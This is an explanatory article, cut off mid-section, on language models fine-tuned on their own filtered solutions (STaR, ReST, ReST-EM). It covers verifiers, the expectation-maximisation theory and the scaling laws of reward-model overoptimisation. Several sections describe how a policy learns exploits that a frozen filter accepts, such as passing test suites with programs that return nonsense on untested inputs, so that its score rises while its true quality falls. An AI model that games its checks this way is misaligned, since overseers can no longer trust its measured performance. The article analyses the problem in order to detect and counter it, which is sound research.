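# Keeping verifiers and filters current when language models train on their own filtered outputs

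## How a model is trained on its own filtered solutions

Self-training with a filter is a family of methods for improving a language model at tasks such as mathematics, programming and translation without asking people to write more worked examples. The model writes many candidate solutions, a filter keeps some of them, and further training on those (fine-tuning) makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The improved model then writes the next batch. In reinforcement learning terms, the model that writes the solutions is the policy. One pass of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is a round. The policy changes every round while the filter often stays the same, and how much that matters depends on the kind of filter and how it was made.

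### One problem through one round

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that several of these methods train on. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person eats 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

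Suppose that a policy writes four solutions to a problem that asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. The first multiplies four by two to get eight dozen, converts that to 96 cookies and divides by 16 to get 6. The second multiplies 24 cookies per batch by four to get 96, then also divides by 16. The third ignores the word "dozen", divides 8 cookies among 16 people and answers one half. The fourth adds four and two and answers 6. A filter that compares final answers with the key accepts every solution except the third, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. The fourth is a false positive, a bad solution that the filter accepts. Fine-tuning on the accepted solutions then raises the probability of all three. When the policy samples again, it will probably reach 6 more often, partly because it will add four and two more often.

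In symbols, let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives solution y to problem x, and let F(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts the solution and 0 if it does not. Fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximises the average, over the sampled solutions, of

F(x, y) · log π(y | x).

A rejected solution has weight zero, so its probability falls only because training raises the probability of accepted ones. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR* that this approximates ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In such a loop, the policy learns about quality only through F.

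### From board games to language models

The pattern is older than its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain of stones. Their method has an apprentice, a neural network that picks a move at a glance, and an expert, a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations before it picks one. A round has four steps:

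1. The apprentice plays against itself, which yields a collection of positions.
2. In each position the expert searches and returns its chosen move, or the share of its simulations that went to each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's output from the position alone.
4. The search takes the new apprentice as its guide. It gives a bonus to moves that the apprentice rates as likely, and it can use a network's estimate of who is winning instead of playing every line to the end.

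*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, also learns by imitating its own search. The fourth step makes the expert stronger in every round. Anthony and colleagues observe that this matters because the gap between expert and apprentice limits what the next apprentice can gain. In the language-model versions, the expert is the policy's own samples plus a filter. The samples improve from round to round, but the filter stays the same unless someone changes it. Zelikman and colleagues list their fixed expert among the differences between their method and expert iteration.

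That method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples for the prompt. For each question, the model writes one chain of reasoning and an answer, choosing the most likely next word at each step (greedy decoding). If the answer matches the known answer, the solution goes into the training set. If it doesn't, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct among the five options. If the model then reaches the correct answer, its reasoning also goes into the training set, without the hint, as though the model had found it unaided. The process repeats until performance levels off.

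The hint addresses a limitation of the plain loop, in which the model learns nothing from questions it never solves. But a model that is shown the answer can work backwards to a justification. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left the hint out of their loop and report that in preliminary trials the hint led to many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

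Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many solutions per question instead of one, and does so in a single round rather than many. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) take a model already trained on human-written solutions and have it generate up to 100 more per question, with enough randomness that they differ. A program drops any solution with a wrong final answer or a calculation that Python finds to be incorrect. From the rest, it keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations. Both sound solutions to Beth's problem survive because they use different equations, but a reworded copy of either would be dropped. The unsound solution that adds four and two also survives, because its sum is correct, its answer matches the key, and no other solution has the same list of equations.

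ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) filters outputs by graded scores instead of marking them right or wrong. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation, which has no answer key, so it used a reward model, a trained model that gives an output a numerical score. In the Grow step, the policy generates many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them. Several Improve steps then use the same batch. Each fine-tunes the policy only on the translations that score above a threshold τ, which rises from one Improve step to the next. The thresholds come from the series 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means training on the whole batch. The first threshold that filters anything out has to be above the current policy's average score. As the threshold rises, the remaining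 translations score higher but there are fewer of them, so the later steps use a lower learning rate to avoid overfitting. The policy generates a new batch only after these Improve steps. ReST reuses each batch this way because sampling from a large model takes a lot of compute.

Raising the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 selects more strictly for whatever the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't update the reward model.

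ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, simplifies ReST for problems with a checkable answer. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model to them. The reward is binary, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same solutions and one Improve step per round is enough. The policy generates 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, and at most 10 accepted solutions per problem enter the training set. Without that cap, easy problems, where nearly every solution passes, would dominate the training set. Each round fine-tunes the base model instead of the latest policy. This limits how far the policy drifts from the base model but does not stop the drift, because the training data still come from the latest policy.

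| Loop | Filter | Fine-tuning starts from | Human-written solutions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | tree search, with the latest apprentice as guide | a new network | none needed |
| STaR | answer key | the pretrained model | none beyond the examples in the prompt |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | answer key, arithmetic check, removal of duplicates | the pretrained model | yes |
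| ReST | reward model with a rising threshold | the latest policy | yes (reference translations) |
| ReST-EM | answer key or unit tests | the pretrained model | no |

### What can serve as a filter

An exact checker applies a fixed rule. An answer key compares final answers, a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and a proof checker checks every step of a formal proof. None of these is trained, so none depends on what an earlier policy wrote. They can still be wrong, though. Cobbe and colleagues print three sample problems from GSM8K, and the key to one of them looks mistaken. Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3, gets 25 and answers 11. A filter using this key would reject every correct solution and accept only wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues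 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of the problems contain errors that break them.

When no rule is available to check solutions, or the rule is too coarse, a trained model called a verifier can estimate whether a solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model for two passes over the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict these labels. It gives a probability of correctness after every token (a word or piece of a word), although it learns from a single label for the whole solution. The paper acknowledges that solutions with flawed reasoning but the right final answer are labelled correct. Cobbe and colleagues used the verifier to pick the best of many candidates at test time, but with a threshold on the probability, it can also filter training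 data.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lambert describes the usual set-up in *Lecture 2* of his course on learning from human feedback. Each step carries a label of incorrect, neutral or correct, and the model learns to predict that label at the end of the step. Producing these labels takes more work than comparing an answer with an answer key, since somebody has to read the steps, but the model may then catch an error such as adding four batches and two dozen to get six.

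Preference reward models suit tasks without a right answer. Their training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, together with a person's choice of the better one. If the model gives the chosen response a score r₁ and the other a score r₂, the standard assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) is that a judge prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes. This kind of training therefore does not by itself determine what score is good enough.

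Many loops therefore keep the top-scoring response to each prompt instead of using a fixed cut-off. Every prompt then contributes a response, even when all its responses are poor. The alternative is to keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, which favours easy prompts. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the prompt whose responses score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 contributes one response under the first rule and none under the second.

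Finally, the policy or a copy of it can judge the policy's work. The prompt contains two answers and instructions to give an explanation and a verdict in a fixed format. A cruder version uses a vote, in which the policy solves the problem many times and the most common answer is treated as correct. In Beth's case, three of the four samples give 6, so the vote picks 6. Singh and colleagues cite a loop by Huang and colleagues (2022) that filters by vote. Neither version requires anyone to collect labels, but nothing outside the model corrects its judgments. If the latest policy does the judging, the filter changes every round and may get better or worse, whereas a saved copy keeps the filter fixed.

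### Why a learned filter describes an earlier policy

A learned filter must be trained before the loop can use it, so its training data must come from a model that existed before the filter. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice for verifiers, which is to train them on solutions from a single frozen model, with labels for the correctness of either the final answer or each step. Lambert's pipeline for preference models follows the same order, collecting comparisons first, then training the reward model, then filtering.

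Cobbe and colleagues sampled from an early model because, after two passes over the data, the solutions became too alike to make good training material for the verifier. The verifier therefore learned to distinguish the right and wrong solutions of a half-trained model, with that model's typical mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that it may often do so using fairly coarse heuristics that work on a given model's output, rather than by checking the solution thoroughly. Such heuristics can work well as long as the solutions come from a similar model.

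Each round of training moves the policy towards outputs that the filter scored highly, so if the filter gives high scores to some bad outputs, the policy tends to produce more of them. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. They suggest, as future work, collecting human judgements of the latest policy's outputs between Grow steps and using them to fine-tune the reward model, which serves as the filter.

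Each round, Hosseini and colleagues add the current policy's solutions, both right and wrong, to the verifier's training data. They use an answer key or a test suite, not the verifier, to select the solutions the policy trains on. The verifier chooses among candidate solutions at test time.

### Exploitable and uninformative filters

A filter is exploitable when the policy can produce bad outputs that the filter accepts. For example, a verifier might be trained on solutions from an early policy that usually laid out its calculations neatly when it solved a problem correctly and rambled when it didn't. The verifier would then learn to treat neat layout as evidence of a correct solution. If 60 of 100 solutions from that policy are good, the verifier might accept 54 of them and 4 of the 40 bad ones, so about 7 per cent of the policy's new training data is bad. Some rounds later, the policy still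 gets 60 right but lays out half of its 40 bad solutions neatly. The verifier accepts those 20, 2 of the other bad ones and the same 54 good ones. Now 29 per cent of the training data is bad, yet the acceptance rate has risen from 58 to 76 per cent, as it would have if the policy had improved. When the filter's score rises while true quality stalls or falls, this is called overoptimisation.

Exact checkers have the same weakness. A program passes the test suite if it returns the expected output for each tested input, even if it returns nonsense for every other input.

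A filter can become uninformative without making any mistakes if it no longer separates the current policy's outputs. After enough rounds, all 32 solutions to Beth's problem may end in 6, and the answer key accepts them all. The training set is then a sample of what the policy already writes, and fine-tuning on it trains the policy to keep writing the same way. Yuan and colleagues came close to this with the largest model they sampled from, a 33-billion-parameter model. Nearly nine in ten of its solutions passed the answer key, on questions it had already seen in training, and most of them repeated the same few calculations. STaR's hint is for the opposite extreme, a problem so hard that no solution passes.

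The loss of information can be harder to see with a learned filter. If the verifier gives similar scores to good and bad solutions from the current policy, selection among them is close to random. A loop that keeps the best of four responses to each prompt will still have an acceptance rate of exactly 25 per cent, so detecting the problem requires other signs, such as scores that bunch together or a poor match between the scores and fresh labels.

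The two faults are also detected in different ways. When an answer key passes everything or nothing, the acceptance rate shows it immediately. Exploitation doesn't show up in the filter's own numbers, because the filter scores the bad solutions as good, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted solutions by other means.

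## Theory: what repeated filtering does to a policy

Expectation-maximisation, the "EM" in ReST-EM, explains why a policy improves when it trains on its own accepted solutions. Its acceptance rate rises, but its accuracy may not.

### Filtering and refitting as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues begin with a yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that a solution counts as good, and let the probability of O = 1 grow with the reward. For a filter, this probability can simply be a(x, y), the chance that the filter accepts solution y to problem x. A policy π then produces a good solution to x with probability

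A(x) = Σ π(y | x) · a(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible solution. A(x) is the acceptance rate on problem x, and the aim is to raise its logarithm.

The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the derivation raises a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q(y | x) over solutions, and multiply and divide each term of the sum by it. A(x) is then an average, over solutions drawn from q, of a · π / q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

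log A(x) ≥ E_q[log a(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ π).

E_q stands for the average over q. KL(q ‖ π), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart q and the policy are, and is zero only when they are identical. Each round has two steps:

1. The expectation step keeps the policy fixed and picks the q that makes the right-hand side largest. This turns out to be π(y | x) · a(x, y) / A(x), the policy's own distribution reweighted by the filter. Nobody has to calculate it, because sampling from the policy and discarding what the filter rejects gives draws from exactly this q.
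2. The maximisation step keeps q fixed and picks the policy with the smallest KL(q ‖ π). This is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the accepted solutions, which is what fine-tuning does.

Singh and colleagues note that neither step can lower the bound. The expectation step makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so raising the bound in the maximisation step also raises A(x), and the acceptance rate never falls.

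With more than one problem, an exact maximisation step would give every problem the same total weight. ReST-EM instead counts each accepted solution once, so problems with more accepted solutions get more weight. Its cap on solutions per problem only partly evens this out.

### Where a frozen filter leads

Suppose that the maximisation step fits q perfectly. The new policy then equals q, so a round multiplies the probability of each solution by its chance of acceptance and rescales the total to 1. A frozen filter applies the same factors every time. After t rounds the policy is proportional to

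π₀(y | x) · a(x, y)^t,

where π₀ is the starting policy. The starting probability enters this formula once and the chance of acceptance t times. If the filter accepts one solution 10 per cent more often than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of 1.1 in every round. In the long run all the probability goes to whatever the filter accepts most often, however rare it was at the start, provided that the starting policy could produce it at all.

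An answer key either always accepts a given solution or always rejects it, so the acceptance probability is 1 or 0. Raising either number to the power t leaves it unchanged, so filtering has its full effect in the first round. Suppose a policy solves Beth's cookie problem soundly half the time, reaches the correct answer of 6 by unsoundly adding four and two a quarter of the time, and gets a wrong answer the rest of the time. The first round removes the wrong answers and leaves two sound solutions for every unsound one, a ratio that further rounds don't change.

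Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a matching result for graded rewards. Their motivating example is an image generator whose users each pick a favourite from K pictures, and the favourites train the next model. The chance of picking picture x is proportional to e^r(x), where r is its reward. When K is very large, t rounds of this give a distribution proportional to π₀ · e^(t·r), where π₀ is the starting model's distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same solution when it maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, with β = 1/t. Running more rounds is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty for leaving the starting model.

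When the best of K pictures is chosen, no picture can become more than K times as likely in one round, so a small K, such as four, slows the process but doesn't change the limit. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward pictures that the starting model could produce, in their original proportions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows for users with different tastes and reaches the same limit when it ignores individual fluctuations.

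### How much accuracy one round adds

Let z be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and take all averages over the current policy's solutions to one problem. The accuracy before the round is E[z]. After an exactly fitted round it is E[a·z] / E[a], the correct share of what the filter accepts. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain:

Cov(a, z) / E[a].

If p is the current accuracy, and the filter accepts correct solutions at an average rate a₊ and wrong ones at a₋, the covariance equals p · (1 − p) · (a₊ − a₋). For an exact checker, a₊ is 1 and a₋ is 0, so the acceptance rate is p, and dividing the covariance by it gives a gain of 1 − p. One round then reaches 100 per cent on any problem that the policy can solve at all. The gain is zero when the filter is uninformative, accepting all the policy's solutions equally often, and negative when it accepts wrong solutions more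 often than correct ones.

Replacing z with a in the same formula gives the change in the acceptance rate. The covariance of a with itself is its variance, so the acceptance rate rises by Var(a) / E[a], which is never negative. Ferbach and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for graded rewards, so the more the reward varies among the current outputs, the more its average must rise. The average score from a frozen filter therefore keeps rising until the filter gives all the policy's outputs the same score, whether or not accuracy also rises.

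### A rare exploit

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes correct solutions 40 per cent of the time, and the filter accepts these with probability 0.8. Another 59 per cent of its solutions contain ordinary errors, and the filter accepts these with probability 0.1. The remaining 1 per cent are exploits, wrong solutions that the filter accepts with probability 0.95.

| Policy | Correct (%) | Ordinary errors (%) | Exploit (%) | Acceptance rate | Share of wrong solutions accepted |
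|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40.0 | 59.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| After round 1 | 82.4 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| After round 2 | 94.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| After round 3 | 95.7 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After round 4 | 95.2 | 0.03 | 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The ratio of correct solutions to ordinary errors grows by a factor of eight in each round, and nearly all the early progress comes from removing those errors. The ratio of exploits to correct solutions grows by a factor of only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. For three rounds, the accuracy lost to the exploit is too small to notice beside the gains. By round 4 hardly any ordinary errors remain, and accuracy starts to fall while the acceptance rate keeps rising. The exploit outnumbers correct solutions by round 22, when the acceptance rate has reached 0.88.

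The last column, the filter's error rate on wrong solutions, changes most. It rises from 11 to 90 per cent in three rounds, although the filter itself does not change. Training removes the ordinary errors that the filter can recognise, so nearly all the remaining wrong solutions are of the kind it accepts. An error rate measured on the starting policy's solutions is therefore badly out of date by round 4.

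Suppose we retrain the filter after round 3 so that it accepts the exploit with probability 0.2 but is otherwise unchanged. Accuracy after round 4 is then 98.9 per cent instead of 95.2. The acceptance rate falls from 0.79 in round 3 to 0.77 in round 4, so a drop in acceptance after retraining can be a sign that the filter has improved.

Retraining is also easier at that point than at the start. The exploit makes up 99 per cent of the wrong solutions that the filter accepts in the fourth round, but only 14 per cent in the first, when someone checking a sample of them would mostly find ordinary errors.

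Limiting how far the policy drifts does not have the same effect. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of acceptance, a drift penalty with β = 1/t is equivalent to t rounds of filtering. No penalty gets this example above 95.7 per cent, because penalties don't change how the filter ranks the exploit.

According to Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *SIFR*, image generators trained on their own reward-weighted outputs eventually collapse onto a narrow set of images. They propose giving below-average images negative weights and adding a different kind of limit, a cap on how far the model can move from a running average of its recent versions. This kept training stable in their experiments. But the running average moves with the model, so the cap limits how fast the model drifts, but not how far it can drift in total.

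Mixing in trusted data works better against the exploit. Once the ordinary errors have gone, the exploit can grow by at most 19 per cent a round relative to correct solutions, so it dies out if more than about 16 per cent of each round's training data are solutions known to be correct. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar general result, that when each round mixes in data from a fixed reference distribution, the average reward stays above its starting level and the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference.

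### Where real training departs from the formulas

No real loop fits q exactly. With 32 samples per problem, an exploit that makes up 1 per cent of the solutions does not appear on nearly three problems in four, so it may take hold later than the formula predicts, or only on some problems. Rare correct solutions can be lost in the same way. ReST-EM restarts from the base model in each round and ends fine-tuning when the reward on a validation set stops improving. The starting point would not matter if the fit were exact, but a short fine-tuning run leaves the policy somewhere between the base model and its training data.

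The example also assumes that the filter decides at random each time it sees a solution, but many trained verifiers always give the same text the same score. For such a filter, "accepts with probability 0.8" means that it always accepts four-fifths of the correct solutions and always rejects the rest. A policy that memorised the accepted texts exactly would reach 82.4 per cent in round 1 and stay there, because the filter would accept everything it wrote. The later rounds of the example require a policy that learns the kind of solution and then writes new ones, of which the filter again accepts the same share.

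Language models generalise in roughly this way, but they can also pick up whatever the accepted errors have in common. An ordinary error written in the style the verifier favours would then have more than a 0.1 chance of being accepted, so the example is optimistic in this respect.

Finally, the formula only multiplies probabilities, so a kind of solution with zero probability never appears. But a neural network uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one changes what it writes for others. As a result, a loop can come to solve problems it used to fail, and exploits can arise that no early sample contained. The formulas are therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its timing.

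### The generation-verification gap

The gain from one exactly fitted round has a name in work on models that judge their own solutions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the solutions, and J(f) is their average true quality. The verifier g gives each solution a score û_g, the function w turns scores into weights, and f[w(û_g)] is the distribution of f's solutions after reweighting. If w is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, this is ordinary filtering. If true quality also means correctness, the gap on a single problem is exactly Cov(a, z) / E[a]. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

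The gap shrinks as the model improves, even if its judgement stays just as good, because a model with 99 per cent accuracy can gain only one more percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain still possible. In the three-class example, the gaps in rounds 1 to 4 are 42.4, 12.1, 1.2 and −0.5 percentage points, while the relative gaps are 71, 69, 22 and −11 per cent. The absolute gap falls from round 1 to round 2 only because there is less room for improvement. The filter itself starts to fail in round 3, when the relative gap drops from 69 to 22 per cent.

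Song and colleagues list three conditions for progress. The model's solutions to a problem must differ in quality, the verifier's weights must correlate with true quality, and fine-tuning must reproduce the reweighted distribution. If the fine-tuned model's quality falls short of the reweighted distribution's by at most ε, the model improves in that round by at least the gap minus ε. They warn that a model can also beat the reweighted distribution for trivial reasons, such as learning the answer format that a benchmark expects. Measuring the gap directly avoids counting such gains as better reasoning.

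Whether the gap is positive depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three sources of a positive gap. Some problems are computationally harder to solve than to check, facts can be easier to recognise than to recall, and both people and models can appreciate writing they couldn't produce. The verifier's judgement can be checked against a fixed standard only in the first two cases.

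### What a model can learn from its own judgement

Without outside feedback, a model that trains on its own outputs can't gain information it doesn't already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the model can still benefit, because some of that information is hard to extract. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. They use the term "sharpening" for training the model to produce that response directly. The filter is the base model's own log-probability, which is fixed from the start.

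The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model writes its most probable response, y*. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average over problems of 1 / π_base(y* | x). If y* has a probability of one in 50 on every problem, the coefficient is 50, which is also the number of samples it takes on average to see y* once. They prove that for any method that only samples responses and evaluates their probabilities, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to that limit. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploration can need fewer samples for some classes of model.

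This analysis covers one pass of training, but it fits the formula for a frozen filter. If the chance of acceptance is proportional to the base model's probability of the response, then after t rounds the policy is proportional to π_base^(1 + t). If the latest policy is the judge instead, each round squares the distribution, and after t rounds it is proportional to π_base^(2^t). Both judges concentrate the policy on the base model's most probable answer, but a judge updated only on the policy's own beliefs does so faster. For example, suppose the most probable answer to a problem is wrong, with a probability of 40 per cent against 35 for the correct one. After three rounds, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are 1.7 to 1 with the frozen judge and 2.9 to 1 with the updated one.

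Sharpening therefore helps only where probable responses tend to be good. Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones in every combination of model and task they tested. But accuracy sometimes fell as the model chose among more samples. One cause was that the model was too weak for its probabilities to be very informative. Another was that short responses have higher probabilities, so selection favoured answers that skipped the reasoning.

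Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how such a loop develops over time. They track two quantities. U_s is the average negative log-probability of a single sampled response, and U_v is the same average for responses that the model has selected from several of its own. Lower values mean a more certain model. With G = U_s − U_v, their equations are

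dU_s/dt = −α · (kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β · (kG − b).

Both quantities fall at rates that depend on the gap between them. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the ordinary samples catch up with the selected ones. The gap then decays exponentially towards b/k, which need not be zero.

The total fall in U_s is α / (α − β) times the amount by which the gap shrinks. Before the loop stalls, U_s falls by exactly that amount if the selected responses never improve (β = 0), and by twice that amount if they improve half as fast as the ordinary ones. In this model, the final result therefore depends on both the initial gap and whether selection keeps improving along with the policy.

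Sun and colleagues chose these equations because they fit the curves well, and did not derive them from how networks learn. Over ten epochs of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in U_s, U_v and the gap. But U_s and U_v measure certainty, and a model can become certain of wrong answers. In these runs, accuracy did rise, from 30 to 45 per cent on the training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset.

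Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected responses with ones from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Their equations predict that the total amount of such data matters and that its timing hardly does. On MATH, Phi-4-mini's accuracies with early, evenly spread and late use were within 0.7 points of each other. For Llama-3.2-3B the spread was 2.2 points, which is not small compared with the average benefit of 3.4 points. On GSM8K, the outside responses made Llama-3.2-3B slightly worse, and they were no better than the responses it could already select for itself.

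The effect of renewing a filter can depend on when it is renewed. The equations don't show this because they assume that selection improves throughout, which rules out exploits. In the three-class example, timing matters because the exploit grows.

### Learning a verifier with two kinds of error

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that, like process reward models, judge each step of a solution. A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one. The verifier learns online. It judges one solution at a time, and an oracle, such as a human expert, then identifies the first faulty step. The solutions may arrive in any order and from any source, so the guarantees also hold for a policy that changes every round. The theory assumes that some verifier in the candidate set always agrees with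 the oracle.

How many mistakes such a learner makes depends on how strict it has to be about soundness. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate verifiers. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates discards at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 10. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept only what all remaining candidates accept. Each wrongful rejection may then eliminate just one candidate, so in the worst case the learner makes 1,023 mistakes. If the learner may make one soundness mistake, meaning it accepts a wrong step once, the bound that Balcan and colleagues give for finite sets limits the total to 44. If it may make two, the limit is 18.

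They apply this to a fixed generator that has at least a minimum chance of writing a correct next step. If that chance is one half at each of ten steps, the generator completes a correct solution about once in 1,000 attempts. The learned verifier lets it retry each step until an attempt passes, and the system answers "I don't know" if none does. The guaranteed limit on wrong finished solutions depends only on the verifier's soundness errors. Completeness errors mostly lead to extra attempts or an abstention, which is why Balcan and colleagues consider soundness more important.

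Repeated fine-tuning makes completeness errors more serious than that. In the three-class example, the exploit comes to dominate in the long run only because the filter rejects one correct solution in five. If the filter accepted correct solutions with probability 0.97, the exploit, accepted with probability 0.95, would slowly become rarer relative to them. A frozen filter can therefore go wrong by rejecting too many good solutions, even if the rate at which it accepts bad ones doesn't change.

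*Verify to Amplify* also contains a formal argument for training a verifier on the solutions that result from its own decisions. The proof constructs a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then starts proposing a particular bad step that it otherwise almost never proposes. Records of this generator working with a perfect verifier almost never contain the bad step, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. A verifier trained on these records rejects a correct step early on, which triggers the bad step, and the verifier then has no basis for rejecting it.

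Suppose a family of verifiers has Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension d, a measure of its complexity, and there are m training records. The learner in this construction has a soundness error of at least about d/m, unless it rejects a large share of correct steps. A learner that gets labels on its own interactions with the generator reduces this error to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

The construction is a worst case, and its generator reacts to the verifier within a problem but never changes its weights. It still resembles a frozen filter in a training loop in one respect, because in both cases the verifier's own mistakes lead to inputs unlike its training data. The better result also needs an oracle that can label whatever the generator writes next. Balcan and colleagues show that when each problem has only a few correct solutions, a stored list of all of them can replace the oracle. Even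 then, the verifier must train on steps that the generator writes in response to the verifier's current decisions.

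## Simulations in which the true score is known

The three-class example can track accuracy from round to round because it uses invented numbers. In a real loop, that would take a constant supply of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model take the place of the people. Whatever score this gold reward model gives counts as the true score. Their experiments have four steps:

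1. The policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determine which response in each pair counts as preferred.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels.
3. Selection or training favours responses that the proxy scores highly.
4. The gold model scores the same responses, but nothing in the loop uses those scores.

Comparing the proxy and gold scores shows overoptimisation directly. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

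One of the prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a 12-million-parameter proxy picks the best of 10 responses, it picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses it picks one about a tornado, which raises the proxy score to 0.90 and lowers the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 it picks one about a pothole, and the gold score rises to 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

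### The rise and fall of the gold score

Picking the response with the highest proxy score out of n is called best-of-n selection. It changes no weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of this divergence and find that the average gold score, counted from zero at the start, follows

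R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

For n = 100, the logarithm is 4.61 and the fraction is 0.99, so the divergence is 3.62 nats and d is 1.90. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises by 1.00, almost exactly its peak gain. For n = 60,000, d is 3.16 and the gain is only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

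For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is d · (α − β · log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Overoptimisation therefore occurs with more than one training algorithm.

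Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the gold score peaks later and higher. The coefficients change roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More data also helps, although Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't.

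### More labels from the same policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the gold score depends on the amount of comparison data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and they select from up to 8,192 responses. As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that selection can reach grows with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Under the square-root rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four-fifths as much to the score as going from 600 to 6,000.

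They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where gold scores follow a normal distribution:

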